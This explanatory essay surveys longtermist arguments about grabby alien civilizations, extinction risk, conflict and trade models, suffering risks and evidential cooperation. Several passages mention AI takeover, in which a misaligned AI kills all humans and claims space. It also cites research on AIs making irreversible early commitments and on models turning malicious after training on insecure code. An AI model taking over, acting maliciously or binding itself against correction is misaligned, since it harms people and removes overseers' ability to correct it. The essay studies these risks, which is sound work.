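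*Beyond Existential Risk* mentions aliens only in passing, but the same calculation applies to one of its examples. In the example, governments consider forming a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% worse through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. Even without aliens, the harm would outweigh the benefit. If aliens would use 84% of the space just as well as we would if we went extinct, the benefit of removing the risk shrinks to about 0.16% of the future's value, while the harm remains 5%.

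The paper recommends trying to influence what gets locked in, such as the values people give to the first very capable AI systems or the rules for dividing up space. It argues that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and that earlier events could affect how it turns out. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues the opposite: extinction is an unusually clear way for present events to affect the world trillions of years from now, and few other things we do seem likely to have predictable effects for that long. Alien neighbours can make preventing extinction less valuable without making it any more likely that someone can improve the values that spread.

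Riché still draws practical conclusions. Work on nuclear war and engineered pandemics would lose much of its long-term importance, though the case for protecting people alive today would remain. Some AI safety work would also lose importance, because it mainly raises the chance that Earth's civilization expands at all. In an invented example with 100 equally likely futures, an aligned AI expands from Earth in 40, a misaligned one expands in 40, and nothing expands in 20. A project then makes expansion happen in ten of those last 20, with an aligned AI in five and a misaligned one in five. Aligned expansion rises from 40 futures to 45, but it is still half of all expansion. If others would have used the space about as well as Earth's expansions do on average, the project has achieved almost nothing. Riché therefore wants to raise the chance of alignment given that something from Earth expands.

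### If a misaligned AI would expand anyway

The formula changes when the danger is an AI that would take the space itself. The gain from alignment is then *V* × (*h* − *m*), where *m* is the value per unit of space under that AI. *s* and *a* drop out because the neighbours don't get the space in either case.

This makes "extinction risk" a misleading label for much of the danger from AI. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that a principle of maximising the survival of Earth-originating civilization would not recommend work on alignment, because an AI takeover could kill every human without ending that civilization. A commenter in the discussion thread for the Effective Altruism Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week in March 2025 similarly said that reducing AI risk is almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die.

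Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument in an Alignment Forum essay. He expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away. He argues that even if they are friendly, how humanity builds AI matters a great deal, because a sphere around Earth about 250 million light-years in radius will go either to something wonderful or to something worthless. That sphere is about three millionths of the affectable universe. Earth's civilization takes about 300 times as much space in Cook's best-fit world, so the stakes could be considerably higher than Soares suggests.

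His argument is strong for misaligned AI, because friendly aliens can't help if the AI already occupies the space. It is much weaker for a pandemic, since the same aliens might eventually arrive and use the sphere well. Soares rejects letting ourselves die out and leaving space to aliens for a different reason, which is that he expects them to use it much less well than humans would.

Riché proposes a backup plan for when alignment fails, which is to stop the misaligned AI from expanding. Developers might, for instance, give early AI systems a preference against settling space, and remove it once they can reliably correct those systems. By the formula, the plan gains *V* × (*s* × *a* − *m*). It is worth 84% as much as successful alignment if *s* is 0.84, others are as good as we are, and the AI would produce nothing of value. If the others would produce nothing of value either, the plan gains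 nothing unless the AI would do something actively bad. MacAskill similarly considers a misaligned AI that promotes suffering much worse than one that promotes something valueless, so the outcome can still be improved after alignment has failed.

### Would others share our values?

Riché gives two reasons for expecting other civilizations to do about as well as ours. We know very little about how a civilization's ancestry affects what it does billions of years later, so we have no clear basis for predicting a difference. And becoming grabby may be so demanding that evolution produces similar traits in every species that manages it.

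The first reason is weaker than it looks. Not knowing which way aliens differ from us does not make their values equal to ours on average. If civilizations could aim at thousands of different things and we care about only a few of them, most aliens will aim at something we don't value, and *a* will be close to zero. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz made a similar argument in 2018. The values we would hold after careful reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so a civilization descended from ours is more likely to share them. This difference matters because future civilizations will have powerful tools for getting what they want.

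That argument is most persuasive if morality has no objective answer that every intelligent species would discover. Even if there is such an answer, a civilization might discover it and not care. The argument also depends on humans or their intended successors staying in charge, since a misaligned AI from Earth may have no more in common with us than an alien does. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, so any estimate of *a* also has to include what those AIs do with their space.

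Soares thinks a randomly chosen alien species, pursuing what it would want on reflection, would still be much better than an empty universe. But he puts the odds at two or three to one against consciousness being common among advanced aliens, though he calls such numbers off-the-cuff. An astrobiologist who commented on Riché's introduction had the same worry, and would want to test aliens for consciousness before relying on them to fill the universe.

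The importance of a difference in values also depends on how much value varies between possible uses of resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the possibility that the best use is a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, but takes no position on whether this is true. If it is, a civilization, human or alien, that aims at nearly the best use may achieve almost nothing by comparison. The ratio of *a* to *h* would then depend mostly on how likely aliens are to aim at the very best use, compared with us.

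Tyler John, a participant in the Forum's *Existential Choices Symposium* that March, accepted that aliens might take the space but thought it implausible that they would use it equally well. He said he can try to steer humanity toward the best futures but has no way to steer aliens. Riché answered that the hypothesis concerns the value we should expect from each civilization, not how much of it we control. But if John's efforts are likely to succeed, they raise the expected value of Earth's civilization, so it no longer equals that of the others. They also give a reason to keep humanity alive, since nobody can steer an extinct civilization. The strength of that reason depends on the same difficult question of whether anyone can predictably improve the far future.

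There is very little evidence about *a*. Anthony DiGiovanni observed in 2021 that humanity is the only example we have of a species that might settle space, and its record is mixed, since people have gradually extended moral concern to strangers and some animals but have also committed genocide and built factory farms. Better telescopes may help us estimate *s*, but they are unlikely to show what a distant civilization values. One commenter on Riché's introduction concluded that our beliefs are too indeterminate to justify calling any action that affects existential risk good or bad overall. This conclusion goes further than the formula requires, since someone confident that *a* is below *h* can still favour survival, though the formula doesn't help them decide how confident to be.

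## Suffering risks, conflict and cooperation between civilizations

### Why such distant encounters could matter now

If Earth's civilization ever sees another grabby civilization, it will probably be hundreds of millions of years from now. In the world that best fits the observations, the chance that light from one reaches Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 20 million. Even under SIA, Cook finds the chance of contact in the next thousand years negligible.

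In 2022 Matthew Barnett estimated a 0.1–0.2% chance that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) will directly cause human extinction within a thousand years, but called the estimate "non-robust". Grabby civilizations can't harm us before their light reaches us, so those that aren't yet visible should add very little to the risk. Cook thinks the danger is more likely to come from civilizations that nobody has noticed even though their light has already reached us.

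Cook cares about this now because humanity seems likely to hand control of the future to an artificial general intelligence, on purpose or by accident. Some of that AI's features, such as its values, decision theory or commitments, may become permanent. AI systems presumably run other grabby civilizations too. Altruists might therefore try to design AI that is less likely to come into conflict with them.

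By the time it meets aliens, a mature civilization will know far more about them than we do, so nobody needs to plan the meeting today. But it may be unable to undo a commitment that its AI made early on, since commitments are meant to be irreversible.

### How bargaining fails

Cook points to Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, for ways to reduce conflict. It covers cooperation failure, where agents end up with an outcome worse for all of them than one they could have agreed on. War is the obvious example, because it destroys things the two sides could have divided.

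The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page calls the agenda still influential and describes several causes of such failures. Agents can misjudge each other, as when one mistakes a serious nuclear threat for a bluff. They may also be unable to make their promises credible. Intelligence doesn't necessarily prevent these problems. A conflict that we would find terrible may also be only a small loss by the AIs' own standards.

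Being able to make credible commitments is also risky. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the Center's current agenda, gives an example in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately check what the other has done. Both might do it and only later discover that their demands add up to 120%. Between civilizations, the delay before they find out could last millions of years.

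### Cook's model of conflict

In Cook's model, all grabby civilizations leave each other alone with probability *p*, and otherwise they all fight over the whole affectable universe. A civilization's chance of winning is proportional to its territory. The winner gets all the space it could have reached if it had been alone, and the others lose everything. The expected territory of Earth's civilization is then

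*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × (*V* / *G*) × *M*

*V* is the territory a civilization holds in peace, *M* is the territory it could have reached alone, and *G* is the share of all space that grabby civilizations hold.

In the world that a total utilitarian would bet on, *V* is 31% of the affectable universe and *M* is about 63%. If all space is claimed, *G* is 1, so in a war Earth's civilization has a 31% chance of winning 63%, which gives it an expected share of about 20%. If the chance of war is 50%, its expected share is about 25%. War wastes space because the winner can't reach the other 37%, which its rivals had settled.

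Cook finds that if conflict is likely enough, a total utilitarian should act as if there are no neighbours. Multiplying the war term by *f* × *C*, the number of one's copies whose civilizations expand, gives the average utilitarian's formula, *f* × *C* × *V* / *G*, with an extra factor of *M*. Dividing by *G* cancels the advantage of worlds with more copies, so the total utilitarian, like the average utilitarian, shifts toward betting on empty worlds.

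But the formula, as Cook prints it, breaks down in nearly empty worlds. Suppose that grabby civilizations hold only 1% of space overall, and that Earth's civilization gets 63% of its affectable universe because it has no neighbours. *V* / *G* is then 63, which can't be a probability. If the chance of winning is capped at 1, extra copies count again in sparse worlds, and the main effect of certain war is to multiply the weight of full worlds by *M*, which is 63% in the example, or about an eighth if civilizations expand at half the speed of light. Without war, Cook's total utilitarian favours worlds with other grabby civilizations by about 500 to 1, and dividing those odds by eight still leaves about 60 to 1. Conflict is a reason to give crowded worlds somewhat less weight, but the complete switch to empty worlds seems to come from the missing cap.

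A real war could also be much worse than this one, in which the winner loses nothing. Cook's appendix considers vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. A losing civilization might trigger it deliberately. In one example, the decay eventually consumes about half of all space even though only one civilization in a thousand sets it off. Cook calls this highly speculative.

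A "safe Pareto improvement" can make conflict less destructive by changing how agents bargain in a way that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni stresses that this needn't shift bargaining power or require agreement about what is fair. For instance, the civilizations in Cook's model could replace the war with a lottery that has the same odds, with the losers running their territory as the winner wishes. Earth's civilization would still have a 31% chance of winning, but the winner would decide how all the settled space is used, so Earth's expected share would be 31% instead of 20%.

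The AIs might still refuse. If losing a dispute becomes less destructive, each side has more reason to make aggressive demands. There may also be several possible improvements that favour different parties. An AI might also commit early to a policy that rules out such agreements. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers have begun testing whether current models are willing to make such commitments.

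### Cook's model of trade

The trade model is about average utilitarians whose civilization gives up resources that could have raised the welfare of *R* individuals by one unit. In return, another civilization raises the welfare of *xR* individuals by one unit. The trade is worthwhile if *x* is above 1, which could easily happen if, say, the other civilization could prevent suffering in its own territory using almost no resources but has no interest in doing so.

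Cook assumes that the returns follow an exponential distribution, so that the share of trades returning more than *x* is e^(−*kx*). With *k* = 1, about 37% of trades are worthwhile and 14% return at least double. With *k* = 0.1, the figures are 90% and 82%. The second case is very generous, since the average trade returns ten times what goes into it. (Cook prints the density as exp(−*kx*)/*k*, but these percentages fit *k* · exp(−*kx*).)

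A simplified version shows why good trades favour crowded worlds. Without trade, an average utilitarian's stake per copy is *V* / *G*. If trade adds an amount *t* for every unit of space that grabby civilizations hold, the stake becomes

(*V* + *t* × *G*) / *G* = *V* / *G* + *t*

The gain from trade doesn't shrink as space fills up, so worlds with more copies have an advantage again. If *t* is large enough, an average utilitarian should act as if there are neighbours.

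Cook calls both models toy examples. The trade model includes every partner in the affectable universe, but Cook notes that this may be too many, because a partner might have to receive a message and answer it. The trade model also assumes that our choices now can affect how much the trades are worth.

### Would expansion from Earth add to the suffering?

Cook's report doesn't discuss suffering risks by name, although reducing them is the Center's purpose. Conflict is what connects the report to these risks. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that agents cause on purpose, suffering that is a side effect of their projects, and natural suffering that nobody prevents. The Center's 2024 research agenda focused mainly on AIs that deliberately create suffering during conflicts. A civilization that cares about suffering is vulnerable to threats to create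 it.

Neighbours could also increase suffering as a side effect. Cook suggests that grabby civilizations might simulate the histories of other species to learn what kinds of aliens they may meet, and DiGiovanni lists detailed simulations of evolution as a possible source of s-risks. Cook cites Bostrom's estimate that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster could simulate 10²⁹ human lives per second. At that rate, 10⁻¹⁷ of those resources could simulate a trillion people in one second, about ten times as many as have ever lived.

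Someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering has to compare Earth's civilization with those that would otherwise take its space. If others would take 84% of that space, as Riché estimates from Cook's results, Earth's expansion reduces suffering only if they would create at least 19% more suffering per unit of space than Earth's civilization would. This calculation leaves out any suffering caused by interactions between civilizations. In a 2015 essay that Riché quotes, Brian Tomasik warns that adding another competitor could itself be dangerous.

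Tomasik thinks it plausible that humans are more compassionate than a random alien species, because humans particularly value compassion. But a civilization descended from humans might run more computations that resemble human minds, and so create more of what we would recognise as suffering. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that any species able to settle space must have learned to cooperate, and might therefore be more moral than we are. Tomasik replied that such a species could instead keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through a loyalty that doesn't extend to outsiders.

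DiGiovanni argued in 2021 that aliens might evolve to care about suffering roughly as much as humans do, if concern for strangers grows out of cooperation and rational reflection. If that concern depends on particular human cultures, aliens are less likely to share it, though similar economic pressures could produce similar cultures elsewhere. Aliens with values unrelated to ours would create less of what we value, but probably also less of what we consider terrible. DiGiovanni concludes that this deep uncertainty favours improving the quality of future lives over trying to make extinction more or less likely.

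In 2023 Jim Buhler asked whether humanity should specialise in something that grabby aliens will neglect. Reducing suffering could be a candidate if expansion selects for indifference to suffering, because a civilization that holds back for fear of spreading it will get less space than one that doesn't. However, the same selection could operate among groups leaving Earth, so being descended from humans does little to prevent that indifference. The selection is weaker if a compassionate civilization can expand first and act on its concern afterwards.

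Magnus Vinding argued in 2024 that AI safety work that considers only human survival, or only human suffering, will probably ignore how our AI treats other civilizations. He said an impartial approach would count those effects too.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's own work is mostly about AI on Earth. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes two main research programmes, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on the "personas" that language models adopt. The second grew partly out of a finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers also tested whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful, but had not published the results. In 2026 they decided to concentrate on malevolent personas. This work doesn't depend on there being alien civilizations nearby, because AIs on Earth could also fight each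 other.

### Cooperation without contact

Evidential cooperation in large worlds is meant to work even between civilizations that can never communicate. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Suppose you can either take $1 or give your copy $2, and your copy has the same choice. Causal decision theory recommends taking the dollar, since your choice can't affect your copy's. But your copy reasons exactly as you do, so if you give, you will almost certainly receive $2. Evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence about your copy's, therefore recommends giving.

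Oesterheld extends this to distant civilizations that reason somewhat like us but have different values. If we take their values into account, it becomes more likely that they take ours into account. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024), an explainer on which Cook gave feedback, illustrates this with a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth spread over everyone's values. Your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.2 percentage points if it shares your values and by 0.1 points if it doesn't. Your values gain about $21 in expectation if you act selfishly and about $30 if you cooperate, with nearly all of the $30 coming from agents who don't share them.

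With so many agents, the ratio between the correlations matters far more than their size. In this example, cooperation stops being worthwhile if your correlation with agents who have other values is less than about a third of your correlation with those who share yours. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents may correlate much more strongly with those who share their values, and doubts that evidential cooperation should guide humans or early AIs. Chi and Aldred acknowledge that the plausible range of ratios is highly contested.

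The cooperators also have to guess what others want. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats their cooperation as a bargaining problem and finds that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of their values to reach an efficient outcome. They have to find the same weights without talking to each other.

Chi and Aldred's main practical suggestion is to build AI that cooperates with other value systems, whether or not it turns out aligned. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden also thinks it could be valuable to give AI certain good inclinations in case alignment fails, but finds it hard to tell which changes would help and which would do harm.

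This argument depends much less on Cook's disputed results than the conflict and trade models do. Even if we are probably alone in the observable universe, as SSA implies, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many civilizations outside the part we can observe. Cook's report mentions the possibility of such distant trade only in a footnote that cites Oesterheld. Cook's Forum profile lists evidential cooperation as a research topic but lists no posts on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject says it is not a current priority.

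### Will the effects of present choices last?

All these proposals would be pointless if the effects of today's choices fade long before any encounter. When Clifton announced that he was stepping down as the Center's Executive Director, one commenter wrote that nearly everything that matters about an action's effects happens in the first hundred years or so.

In his guide, DiGiovanni answers this kind of objection with "persistent states", conditions that the world rarely or never leaves. Influencing the far future then only requires predicting which state the world will enter, not everything that happens afterwards. The first AI that can outcompete its rivals and protect its goals from interference might create such a state. If that happens this century, an action today could have a permanent effect within the next hundred years. DiGiovanni admits it may be very hard to tell which states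 are more prone to s-risks. He also suggests leaving future people better prepared to prevent s-risks, for example by promoting norms against risking immense suffering.

Lasting effects don't help if we can't tell whether an action does more good than harm. Clifton stepped down in January 2025 because he had come to believe that we are clueless about whether work on s-risks reduces or increases expected suffering. The Center's other conceptual researchers, including DiGiovanni, had reached a similar view. Lock-in makes this problem worse because it would make mistakes permanent too. The Center acknowledges that attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements could sometimes undermine them.

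Cook and Mia Taylor, who took over from Clifton, replied in the same announcement that they took these arguments seriously but remained convinced that the work should continue. They agreed that it is especially hard to be sure of helping when the outcomes they want to prevent are so unlikely. The Center has since worked on what it calls strategic readiness, or finding out when an intervention is robust enough to try.

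Clifton moved toward funding animal welfare, though he wasn't confident that this escapes the problem. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), he and three co-authors explore setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. They argue that this favours helping in the near term. Someone who is clueless about how AI design affects encounters with aliens would then leave those encounters out of the decision.
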